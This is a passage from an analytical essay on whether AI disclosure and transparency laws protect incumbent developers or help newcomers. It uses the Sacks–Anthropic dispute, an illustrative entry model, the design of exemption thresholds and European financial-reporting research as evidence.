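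Frontier AI models differ from one another and change every few months, whereas concrete of a given grade is much the same whoever makes it, and new producers are rare. The AI disclosure laws also do not make companies reveal confidential discounts, but they could still make it easier for the leading companies to coordinate the pace of development. If each leader could see how long its rivals were testing their models, or how far they had automated their research, none would need to rush for fear of what the others might be hiding. The AI Futures Project would welcome that, but customers waiting for better or cheaper models might not.

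Coordination could raise the leaders' profits without reducing the number of firms. High profits normally attract newcomers, so the leaders would stay protected only if something else, such as the price of computing power, kept newcomers out.

### The quarrel over Anthropic

The argument became a public dispute in October 2025. In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said he was "deeply afraid" of systems that their developers do not fully understand. He urged the public to demand information from companies like his, including about AI systems whose goals diverge from people's: "Force us to publish details on this."

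David Sacks, then the White House AI and cryptocurrency adviser, responded the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

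Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue exemption, and that harming start-ups made no sense for the company because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

The exemption is a good answer to the concern about cost but a weaker answer to the concern about regulatory capture, because it confirms that Anthropic helped shape the law, though in a way that spared smaller firms. The point about customers applies only to start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could profit from the difficulties of a start-up training a competing model.

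Sacks had interests of his own as a co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures. A *New York Times* investigation found that he had kept 449 AI-related investments (SFist, 2025) and concluded that he had positioned himself to benefit personally from his role, which he denied (Fortune, 2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called his conflict-of-interest waivers a "sham" (Michigan Public, 2025). a16z also makes money when the start-ups it speaks for do well, but its interests don't always conflict with those of large companies. In a joint policy statement with Microsoft, it said that Little Tech and Big Tech could work together.

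In 2026 Anthropic asked for more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold and for government power to block their release. He mentions no revenue exemption in his summary, so his 2025 defence would not apply to a well-funded newcomer that trained a large model before it had many customers.

In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson argued that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits while start-ups cannot, and that nonprofits funded by Anthropic's investors would supply the experts. He was responding to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators into their offices to prove it. Erickson also quoted Sacks accusing the companies of wanting to form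 a cartel.

The funding links give Anthropic's investors a motive, but they do not show how a rule would affect competition. Erickson put Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a joint slowdown that bound only the leaders would help Meta catch up, while one that bound every company could preserve the leaders' advantage.

Erickson contrasted audits with legal liability for harm, which he said grows with what a product does. Relying on liability would spare a start-up the yearly cost of an audit, but it can also favour large firms, because a single lawsuit that Google could easily afford might bankrupt a small company.

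## The case that the effect depends on how the rule is written

The arguments for and against disclosure may each be right about different rules. A law that made only the largest developers publish their research would give newcomers information and cost them nothing, while a law that made every developer hire an auditor would cost newcomers money and teach them very little. Some people therefore think the effect depends on what companies must disclose, to whom, how soon, and which companies are exempt.

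When Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, Amodei wrote that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors, mostly by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget.

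Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published nearly three months before California enacted SB 53, is an early example. The largest developers would publish a safety framework and system cards, with redactions, and smaller ones would be exempt. Anthropic asked start-ups where to set the threshold, and gave as examples annual revenue of about $100 million or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. Amodei later gave a more defensive reason for separating large companies from small ones. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

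Supporters outside the industry include the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, which in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53's disclosure duties to technical mandates or approval before release. Even Appenzeller and Perault, whose firm has fought many of these rules, wrote that the choice of threshold will determine whether a few powerful companies dominate the AI market. Anthropic also thinks the threshold matters a great deal, but disagrees with them about where to set it.

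### A simple model of entry

A small model makes the claim easier to test. The numbers are illustrative and come from no study. A firm enters the frontier market if

V + S − L − F > E

where V is the value of entering, S is what the firm learns from other companies' disclosures, L is what it loses by publishing its own work, F is its compliance cost and E is the cost of entry.

| Rule | V | S | L | F | V + S − L − F | E | Result |
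|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 110 | Stays out, by 10 |
| Every developer publishes its research | 100 | 25 | 8 | 10 | 107 | 110 | Stays out, by 3 |
| Only large developers publish their research | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 110 | Enters, by 15 |
| Only large developers publish, and only redacted safety reports | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 105 | 110 | Stays out, by 5 |
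| No disclosure rule, for a firm with better prospects | 115 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 115 | 110 | Enters, by 5 |
| Audit duty on every developer, for the same firm | 115 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 108 | 110 | Stays out, by 2 |

When every developer must publish its research, the first firm gains more than the rule costs it, but not enough to enter the market. Exempting it from publishing saves it 18, which is enough for it to enter. Requiring only redacted safety reports closes half the gap, so the firm still stays out. The audit duty keeps out a firm that would have entered with no rule.

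In this model a rule cannot harm an exempt firm, because L and F are zero and S cannot be negative. This is a good answer to the charge that narrow transparency laws protect incumbents. But an exemption only removes a burden, so entry rises only if the large companies publish something that newcomers can use.

Compliance costs also matter only to firms near the margin of entry. A firm with V = 60 stays out under all these rules, and one with V = 200 enters under all of them. Kahn similarly notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though a sandwich shop there must follow many rules. He concedes that large chains probably comply more easily, but says competition survives. The comparison is imperfect because a restaurant is cheap to open. When entry costs billions of dollars, a compliance bill of a few million would seldom change whether a firm enters, and neither would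 a small spillover.

### New information, and old

S should include only information that companies would not have published anyway. Anthropic said in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would formalise practices that it and several other leading developers already followed. If so, newcomers could already read most of what the law requires, and even the value of 5 for redacted safety reports may be too high. Anthropic replies that competition could push companies to publish less over time. On that view, the law prevents S from falling, which would not show up as a rise in entry.

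The effect also depends on how soon the leader must publish. Suppose the leader's research is worth 25 to an exempt newcomer on the day the leader finishes it, and loses half its value every six months. If the leader must publish after six months, the research is worth 12.5 and the first firm in the table enters with 2.5 to spare. After a year it is worth 6.25, and the firm falls 3.75 short and stays out. The break-even delay is about eight months. A six-month delay would therefore give the leader some exclusive use and still let the newcomer enter. If the research lost value fast enough, though, the newcomer would stay out even with a six-month delay.

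The model also holds V fixed, which makes disclosure look better. Five firms could read the same research, enter together and compete away much of the value that attracted them. Leaders who must publish may also do less research. If that cut S from 25 to 9 in later years, an exempt newcomer would again stay out, by a margin of 1, so a rule could help the first group of entrants but not the next.

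*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats the same idea more formally. One company builds a general-purpose model and decides how openly to release it, and another adapts it to a specialised task. A regulator sets how open a model must be to count as open-source and the penalty for falling short. Qiu and colleagues find that the general-purpose model's initial performance determines whether raising the penalty or the openness threshold changes the developer's decision. The same rule could therefore change one company's decision but not another's. Because the second company builds on the first one's model, we can infer little from this result about firms that train rival models.

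### Choosing whom to exempt

Governments have long exempted small firms from rules with fixed costs. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, cites two American statutes that require federal agencies to consider exemptions or lighter standards for small businesses. A small firm is harder to define in AI than in most industries, because a company with few staff and little revenue can train a very capable model.

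*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that the threshold match the purpose of the rule. To encourage start-ups, lawmakers could exempt firms with low revenue or few employees. To prevent misuse, they could base the threshold on how models perform on tests of dangerous abilities, and to prevent widespread disruption, on how many people use a model. A company can estimate its computation before training, but it learns the test results afterwards and the number of users later still, so neither measure can trigger duties that apply to training.

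The state laws pursue safety but exempt some firms for the sake of competition. A critic of California's bill objected in the newsletter post *More on SB 53* that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up trains it. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, argues more generally that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption shifts harmful activity to them. A large company might, for example, pay a small laboratory to train a risky model. California limits this by counting affiliates' revenue when it decides whether a firm is exempt, but a customer is not an affiliate. Such contracts would increase the number of firms training frontier models, though the large companies would still decide what those firms built.

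This conflict of aims makes the exemption look temporary. California's legislators wrote in their findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The critic advised firms to plan as though the exemption would narrow or disappear, and a founder who took that advice would factor in some compliance costs before starting a company.

Another problem with thresholds based on training cost is deciding whose costs to count. Appenzeller and Perault describe a small model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made by training Meta's Llama on examples generated by one of DeepSeek's own models. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 and that all the research behind the model, at both companies, cost nearly $1 billion. A $100 million threshold would exempt the model if only the final run counted and cover it if all the research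 did.

The rule for counting computation has the same ambiguity. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later modifications that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". The critic took this to mean that a firm that fine-tunes, or further trains, someone else's model has no duties, but a reader replied that the wording might add the original run to that firm's total. On that reading, a ten-person start-up could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large open model, although it would have only the light duties of small developers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) suggests counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the computation of the original training. If the original training cost about $100 million, fine-tuning would count only above about $15 million, which few small firms could afford.

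Revenue is easier to measure, but the proposed limits vary widely. Appenzeller and Perault cite a $5 million limit in a Colorado proposal and a $100 billion limit in a Texas one. The Colorado limit would cover many start-ups soon after they found customers. The Texas limit would have covered Google but exempted Anthropic, whose annual run rate Kahn put at $65 billion in August 2026. Legislators who promise to spare small firms may therefore disagree about which firms are small.

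The effect also depends on which revenue counts. SB 53 counts the whole company's revenue, and the critic cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies exceed $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them that trained a frontier model would immediately be a large developer, although most will probably license one instead. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposes counting only revenue from AI. Its duties, including outside evaluations, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. This fills a gap in Amodei's own summary of the proposal. A newcomer with no sales that trained such a model would be exempt if it spent $400 million on research and development, but covered if it spent $1.2 billion.

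### The cost of crossing the line

An exemption can discourage a firm from growing past the threshold, because crossing it brings the full set of duties at once. Suppose firms are exempt up to $500 million in revenue, compliance costs $3 million a year, and a firm keeps 10 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue. The firm would make more profit by stopping at $500 million than by growing to anything under $530 million. *More on SB 53* cites France, where some duties begin at 50 employees. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* found that firms cluster near the emissions limit below which California exempts them from its carbon market, and estimated that ending the exemption would raise productivity by 0.2%.

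A cliff of that size should hardly matter to a fast-growing AI company. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's run rate had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. That is an average increase of more than $20 million a day, so the company would have crossed the $30 million band in under two days.

A duty to publish research would make the cliff much higher. In the entry model, an exempt firm that can read its rivals' research gains 15 by entering. If it expects to outgrow the exemption and then bear the full cost of 18 for publication and compliance, it would lose 3 by entering, so it stays out. Ignoring the discount for later costs, it enters only if it puts the chance of outgrowing the exemption below 15/18, or 83%. A successful firm would also have more research worth copying. If its loss from publication, L, were 20 by then, the total cost would be 30 and the chance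 would have to be below 50%. The cliff therefore deters the founders who are most confident of growing, and they may be the most likely to threaten the leaders.

Lawmakers could make the jump in duties less abrupt by adding them gradually. Amodei favours lighter tests for models behind the frontier than for those at it, and would slow only the very best models. This would help a challenger catch up, but the challenger's burden would rise as it drew level, so the policy would help it less in overtaking.

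### A fixed number in a fast-moving field

A computation threshold fixed in law covers more firms as training gets cheaper. Speakers on a16z's podcast on start-ups call any such number "a time bomb". If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in five years, and many more firms could afford it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its slow and fast scenarios for 2030 gave 61 and 528, so the pace is uncertain, but the number rises in both. One company may train several of these models, but Epoch AI's list of 33 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 already included some from smaller developers such as Mistral and Inflection.

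Better algorithms cause the opposite error. Reason Foundation notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer that needs 4 × 10^26 operations to reach a given level of ability today would need 10^26 after 32 months and less after that. The law would then stop covering new models of that ability but would still cover older, less efficient ones.

One answer is to define the limit relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A limit that covered models within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture about 14 to 16 a year. A relative limit would keep small firms exempt as costs fell, which suits the aim of competition. But it would also release models from the rules because somebody had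 trained a bigger one, and a firm planning a training run could not be sure of its duties without knowing its rivals' plans.

The American laws add a revenue test, so a small firm that crosses the computation threshold takes on only light duties. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, whatever the firm's revenue. Regulators there can consider other criteria, such as the number of business users. They can also change the threshold, but they would have to do so often.

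### Exempt from the law, bound by the customer

Even a perfectly drawn exemption doesn't stop customers from asking start-ups for information that the government doesn't require. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer, which advises start-ups, reports in its *2026 AI Laws Update* (2026) that most start-ups fall below the thresholds of the broad state AI laws, but that those laws already shape supplier contracts and what customers expect. A bank that buys from a large developer can read the developer's safety framework and test results, and may ask a start-up for the same documents. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, likewise reports that start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance burdens. Neither source gives a figure for the cost to start-ups.

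In the entry model, F is then above zero even for a firm that the law exempts. The newcomer that can read its rivals' research would still enter at a cost of up to 15. The firm with better prospects gains only 5 from published safety reports, so it would enter at a cost of up to 10. If customers demanded an audit that cost 12, that firm would stay out, just as it would under a legal duty.

Some of this cost would arise without any law, since careful customers ask questions anyway. Start-ups may also be able to answer them more cheaply by copying published frameworks. Still, an exemption is worth less to a firm that sells to banks and hospitals than to one that sells to individuals.

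### Where the positions divide on the facts

1. How large is the cost of compliance compared with the cost of entry, and how much of it is the same for firms of every size? The case that disclosure protects incumbents through cost needs a large fixed bill.
2. Does a mandate bring out information that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves? If not, it cannot spread knowledge, however well lawmakers design the exemption.
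3. Can a newcomer use what it reads without the computing power, data and customers of an established firm?
4. Do companies that must publish their research do less of it, and does research by other firms make up the loss?
5. When comparable information appears, do investors and customers put more trust in unknown firms, or do they become warier of them?
6. Do exemptions work in practice? Firms may hold back their growth to stay below a threshold, or customers may demand the same documents anyway.
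7. Did the leading companies shape the contents and thresholds of the AI laws to their own advantage, or did they accept terms that cost them something?
8. Do rivals use one another's disclosures to compete harder, or to coordinate?

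## Evidence from financial reporting rules

European accounting law offers the best evidence on several of these questions because it requires some private companies to publish their accounts and exempts smaller ones. Stigler compared American share issues before and after the creation of the SEC, but could not separate the cost of registration from the effect of better-informed investors. In Europe, the exemption limits differ between countries, and several countries set separate limits for publishing accounts and having them audited, so researchers can estimate the effects of publication and auditing separately.

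### Who has to publish

EU directives from 1978 and 1983 require limited-liability companies, whether or not they sell shares to the public, to publish a full set of audited accounts, including a balance sheet, an income statement, explanatory notes and a management report on matters such as strategy, business risks and research. Countries may exempt smaller private companies, typically those under two of three limits: about €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees. Some countries set lower limits and so cover more firms. Around 90% of limited-liability companies are exempt.

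A company exempt from full disclosure usually publishes a shortened balance sheet, and in some countries no income statement, so outsiders cannot work out its profit margin. It must still prepare full accounts for its shareholders and the tax authorities. Losing the exemption therefore adds little paperwork, but it lets competitors, suppliers and customers read the results.

Researchers can measure the effect because the same size limit covers a different share of firms in each industry. Suppose country A exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and country B exempts those with fewer than 20. Suppose also that 10% of hotels have at least 50 employees and 30% have at least 20, while the shares for software firms are 8% and 12%. B's lower limit then covers another 20% of hotels but only another 4% of software firms. If publishing financial reports encourages entry, B's lead over A in new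 firms should be larger among hotels than among software firms. Comparing the two leads removes the effect of anything that makes B friendlier to new businesses in general or makes hotels easier to open everywhere.

The actual share of firms above a limit can be misleading, though. If a government favours its carmakers, more of them will grow past the limits and a few will dominate the market, but the accounting rule will have caused neither. Matthias Breuer therefore applied each country's limits to the same Europe-wide distribution of firm sizes in each industry, and calculated the share of firms that would exceed them.

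### Publishing and auditing have different effects

In *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?* (2021), Breuer used about 115 million yearly company records from 26 countries to estimate how reporting rules affect the entry rate, defined as the share of firms founded within the last two years. Requiring another 10% of an industry's firms to publish full accounts raised the entry rate by an estimated 6% of its average, while requiring another 10% to have an audit cut it by 11% of its average. The entry rate averaged about 18.3%, so these estimates imply a rise to about 19.4% from publishing and a fall to about 16.3% from auditing.

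Publishing accounts also reduced market-share concentration on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and narrowed the spread of profit margins within industries, while auditing changed neither. One would expect both effects of publishing if newcomers used the accounts to find profitable markets and customers used them to find cheaper suppliers.

An audit costs a small private firm about €7,000 a year. At a discount rate of 7%, a founder who expects to pay this indefinitely faces the equivalent of a €100,000 upfront cost, and also has to spend time with the auditor. Breuer found that audit requirements deterred small entrants most, especially where they applied to even the smallest firms.

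Audits might still be worth requiring if they made published accounts more useful to outsiders. Breuer found little sign of that, since publishing had similar effects with or without a matching audit requirement. Many firms also buy audits voluntarily because lenders value them, so a mandate mainly adds audits that firms did not think were worth the price.

Breuer (2025) corrected errors in his computer code that had distorted his measures of how many firms each rule covered. The revised results gave weaker evidence that publishing increases competition and mixed evidence on entry, but they still showed that audit duties are a barrier to entry. The 6% and 11% figures are therefore out of date, and only the direction of the audit finding remains reasonably secure. The claim that fuller reporting raised entry and reduced concentration, which Breuer had also made in ProMarket, now has much weaker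 support.

The 2021 paper also reports a test that did not use the faulty measures. Germany had required limited-liability companies to publish accounts since the 1980s but barely enforced the rule, and only 5–10% complied. Under pressure from the EU, it created a central electronic register in 2007 and began fining companies that did not file. Compliance rose above 90%, and more than 900,000 companies' accounts became public for the first time.

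The rule did not apply to businesses whose owners have unlimited liability, such as sole traders, so it affected some local industries more than others. Breuer used census data for 2003–2012 and found that where limited-liability companies were more common, entry and exit both rose after the reform and concentration fell. This is now the better evidence that publication brings in competitors, although it comes from one country.

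The audit finding is mainly a reason not to extend audits to small AI developers. Illinois requires audits only of large developers, so its law avoids the case in which Breuer found the most deterrence. European firms already had full accounts to publish, but an AI developer may have to write its safety framework from scratch. Even a requirement only to publish could therefore impose a fixed cost on AI developers that it did not impose on the firms in Breuer's data.

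### Fewer firms innovate, but total spending holds up

We can learn little from firm entry about who does the research. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, therefore compared the same exemption limits with answers to the EU's Community Innovation Survey, which asks firms what new products and processes they have introduced and how much they spent on them. Firms answer in confidence, so a duty to publish accounts gives them no new reason to hide their innovations from the survey. The data cover up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. The final version, published in 2025, uses the corrected measure of coverage in its revised analysis.

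Requiring another 10% of an industry's firms to publish financial reports was associated with a fall of 1.8 percentage points in the share of firms that innovated, or about 5% of the average share of 38%. The average firm's spending on innovation fell by 16%, but the industry's total spending did not fall.

Both can be true because the average was logarithmic, which counts a small firm's percentage change as heavily as a large firm's. Suppose nine small firms each spend €100,000 on innovation and a large one spends €9.1 million, for a total of €10 million. If three small firms stop and the large one spends another €300,000, the total is unchanged, but the number of innovators falls from ten to seven and the large firm's share of the spending rises from 91% to 94%.

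Breuer and colleagues found that firms with fewer than 50 employees lost the most, while those with 250 or more increased their total spending. Larger firms also expanded their patent portfolios, presumably because secrets had become harder to keep. Firms developed fewer innovations of their own, but the number of firms that imitated others did not fall significantly. The survey counts anything new to the firm as innovation, but the fall also appeared among products new to the whole market or country.

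Firms read their rivals' published accounts. Breuer and colleagues cite a survey of European private firms in which 48% had downloaded a competitor's accounts and 61% worried that competitors were looking at theirs. Accounts show which products or regions make money, even when they contain no formulas or designs. A competitor can examine a profitable product more closely at trade fairs or take it apart, and a customer who sees a high margin can demand a lower price.

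Knowledge spillovers offset roughly a fifth of the loss. Breuer and colleagues used data on which industries trade with one another to estimate how a firm responds when related firms publish. Firms innovated more when related firms published more. Without this benefit, the share of innovating firms would have fallen by 2.3 points instead of 1.8. This supports the claim that secrecy deprives other firms of useful information, but not the claim that publishing helps them more than it discourages the firms that publish.

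The effect was harsher in Germany, where both the share of innovating firms and their total spending fell after the 2007 reform in local industries with many limited-liability companies. The fall began in 2008, when most accounts first became available, and lasted until the data ended in 2013. It was concentrated where an industry had only one or two local firms, and many of these local monopolists stopped innovating altogether. They had no local rival whose accounts they could read in return, and more profit to hide than firms already competing with many others.

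The 2008 financial crisis could also explain these results, but Breuer and colleagues compared industries within the same county and year, which removes most local economic shocks. They also found that firms more exposed to the reform reported fewer difficulties in financing innovation, whereas a credit crunch would have caused more. This supports O'Reilly and Strauss's argument that comparable figures help firms raise money, though the benefit was too small to offset the lost profits. Most of these firms borrowed from banks that already had private access to their accounts.

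### More sellers and fewer innovators

The German results on entry and innovation are compatible because published accounts can help competitors enter a market while making new products less profitable to develop. Suppose a firm spends €1 million developing a specialised pump and expects to earn €300,000 a year from it for five years, a gain of €500,000 after the development cost. If the firm must publish its accounts, a competitor could see the high margin after two years, copy the pump and drive the first firm's profit down to €100,000 a year. The first firm would then earn €900,000 in all and lose €100,000.

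Customers now have two suppliers and pay less, so the market is less concentrated by any measure of sales. But the first firm will not develop the next pump if it expects to be copied again, and the competitor only copied this one. That would leave neither firm developing new pumps. A larger company that sells many kinds of pump and can protect them with patents may develop the next one instead.

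A disclosure rule can therefore disperse sales while concentrating research. Someone worried about prices would welcome the German reform, but might not if they also wanted many independent firms developing new technology. Breuer's 2021 paper found no clear gain in productivity, which fits a rule that mostly moved profits from existing firms to newcomers and customers.

The worry about concentrated research matters more in AI. Publishing would not address the AI Futures Project's fear of concentrated power if it brought in many sellers of AI products but two or three companies still made the discoveries.

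### Would the pattern reverse in AI?

Breuer and colleagues warn that the shift towards large firms may come from the design of the European rule. The largest firms must publish full accounts in every country, whatever the size limit. Lowering the limit therefore makes more small and medium-sized firms publish, and the largest firms gain new information about them without having to publish more themselves.

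The AI laws work the other way round. Large frontier developers publish the most, and exempt firms can read what they publish. If the effect depends on who has to disclose, the leaders should lose some of their reward for research and smaller firms should benefit from spillovers, which would spread research across more firms.

Two findings support this reversal. In the European data, publishing hurt the firms that had to do it and helped related firms, which fits the idea that the effect depends on which firms disclose. The German one-firm markets suggest that disclosure hurts a firm most when it has large profits to protect and no equally open rival to learn from. A dominant AI company that alone had to publish its research would be in a similar position.

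But Breuer and colleagues could not tell whether large firms gained because they were already publishing or because they were large. A large firm can open a new factory when it learns of a profitable market, or use its bargaining power against a supplier whose margin it can see. A small firm that learns the same fact may lack the money to act on it. The German reform applied to limited-liability companies of all sizes, with no new exemption for small ones, yet it did the most harm to firms in thinly populated local markets, and those firms tended to be small. This suggests that the effect of disclosure rules depends on more than which firms have to disclose.

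The European effects came from firms publishing facts about their profits and strategy, which AI safety documents largely leave out. In the Community Innovation Survey, 80% of firms said their largest market was local or national, and a business that spots a profitable local market can often enter it cheaply. A company that learns how a frontier model works would still need billions of dollars of computing power to match it.

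The reversal would therefore be plausible if lawmakers made only the leaders publish valuable research, but we can't estimate its size from the European percentages. The percentages also give little reason to expect it from the current laws, under which the leaders publish mostly safety information. They do support exempting small firms from any duty to publish research, because the European rule hurt small firms most when it reached them.

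### The American experience

American law makes disclosure expensive to prepare, in addition to any harm companies suffer from revealing information. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate, such as rules on who may approve a payment and who checks the records. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. Much of the cost is fixed, since even a small listed company needs someone to document its systems and someone else to test them.

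Breuer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Allen, Lewis-Western and Valentine, which found evidence that the Act reduced innovation at smaller firms through the cost of compliance. European firms had already prepared their accounts and lost out because others could read them, whereas in America the work of complying seems to have taken money and attention away from research. A rule that made small firms produce new documents and publish them could cause both losses.

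Exemptions reduce such costs. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million from the auditor's examination of their controls. A company just under that line has the same reason to stay small as an AI developer just under a revenue threshold. Direct evidence that companies act on this incentive comes from Europe, where Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya found in 2018 that some private companies deliberately stayed below the size thresholds for publishing accounts. A fast-growing AI company would gain much less by limiting its growth.

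In the 1990s the SEC put companies' filings on EDGAR, its public online database, so that anyone could read them without visiting an office or paying a data service. The companies disclosed no more than before, so the change shows the effect of easier access alone. Breuer and colleagues describe one study that found firms cut their innovation spending and patenting as a result, and another that found more patents across whole industries. They suggest that both could be right, since the first measured the average firm and the second measured the total, which larger firms may have pushed up.

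Requiring AI companies to publish in a standard format would probably have a similar effect. Illinois will require large developers to publish summaries in machine-readable form, which makes it easier for regulators, researchers and rivals to compare companies. How much that matters depends on whether the summaries contain information rivals want.

### Activity moves to firms that disclose less

If publishing financial reports hurts the firms that do it and helps others, business should move to places with looser rules. Breuer and Breuer (2022), in *Uneven Regulation and Economic Reallocation*, looked for this shift across 34 industries in 26 countries, including the United States. For each industry, they measured how many of its own firms had to publish and how many firms in its supplier or customer industries did, including firms in other countries.

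Requiring another 10% of an industry's firms to publish financial reports was associated with a fall of about 14% in the industry's value added, which is the value of what it produces minus what it buys from other firms. When another 10% of firms in its supplying industries had to publish, its value added rose by about 20%. The second figure is larger partly because supplying industries contain about twice as many firms. After adjusting for this, Breuer and Breuer estimated the gain at about 10%, slightly less than the loss. They concluded that the rules mostly moved activity around instead of adding to it. Jobs and investment followed the same pattern.

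These effects are very large for a rule about publishing accounts, and there are reasons to doubt their size. The estimate of the direct loss was often statistically weak because coverage of an industry's own firms usually rose and fell with coverage of its suppliers. Breuer and Breuer also measured coverage with the method from the 2021 paper, before Breuer corrected it. They ran another test that did not need that method, based on when each country opened an electronic business register. Activity again fell in industries where accounts became easier to find and rose in industries linked to them, so the direction of the effects is better supported than their size.

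Activity moved most in industries with easily traded products that differ little between producers, and between nearby countries with similar languages. Breuer and Breuer calculate that Germany gained from its history of secrecy while France lost. They warn that governments could respond by competing to require less disclosure, which would leave everyone with less information.

An AI company can serve customers on another continent in a fraction of a second, so distance would hardly protect a developer whose research became public. A rival in a country with no disclosure law could read the research and publish nothing in return. But developers would gain less from moving their offices than European manufacturers did, because New York's law would still apply to models they deployed in the state. Publication might therefore spread the industry across more countries without reducing the duties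 of the companies already covered.

Who gains also depends on who is close enough to use the information. If a Californian company's research helped only its largest competitor in another country, there would be two strong companies instead of one, and a newcomer might find it no easier to enter. Breuer and Breuer measured activity in whole industries, so their results cannot show which firms gained business.

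### Securities law reaches the AI companies

Anthropic has disclosed more about its business than any AI law required because it decided to sell shares to the public. It had to file a registration statement, called an S-1, under the securities law that Stigler criticised. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft to the SEC. The public version followed on 26 October and had 94 pages of risk factors (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

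Anthropic's S-1 shows that the company has committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these commitments are long-term, while customers can leave at any time. Anthropic would still owe the money if demand slowed.

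The filing also breaks down revenue by customer size. The research firm Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, while about 40 million smaller customers paid the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A competitor can infer that most revenue comes from large business accounts, and that winning even one or two of the biggest would hurt Anthropic.

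Investors also learn about control and strategy from Anthropic's filing. As Mowshowitz reads it, a special class of share gives the founders lasting control, and the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's governance trust. He describes the central business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic expects it must do to keep up with its rivals.

No AI law in force requires a company to publish its computing commitments, its sales to large customers or its founders' voting power. New York's ownership filings will list large stakes but not the voting power each carries. The state laws also keep summaries of risk from internal use confidential.

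Published figures can still be hard to compare. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, against an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of the net loss to changes in fair value. Mowshowitz explains that similar charges earlier in the year arose because a rise in the value of Anthropic's shares forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors, which increased the reported loss. The common accounting language that Strauss and O'Reilly want for AI would still depend on readers who understand it.

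The filing is also a poor substitute for safety reporting, because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and mostly treats AI alignment problems as ordinary business matters. Such a filing may give less attention to a risk that would fall mainly on people who own no shares than to the loss of a large customer.

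The duty also applies only to companies that sell shares to the public, whatever their models can do. Parekh expects OpenAI to list next year, and until it does, it can study Anthropic's finances without publishing comparable accounts. Alphabet is already listed, but its SEC filings cover the whole group, not just Google DeepMind. Anthropic has many competitors, unlike the German local monopolists, but for a time it must reveal more than OpenAI does.

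Anthropic's filing could encourage or discourage start-ups from entering the market. German accounts revealed small, profitable markets that a newcomer could afford to enter, whereas Anthropic's show a market that has grown very fast and a leader that has committed about $800 billion to computing. The customer figures may encourage a founder who plans to sell AI products to large businesses. A founder who plans to train a rival frontier model would mostly learn how much computing power it takes to compete.

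## Evidence from drug trial registries and patent publication

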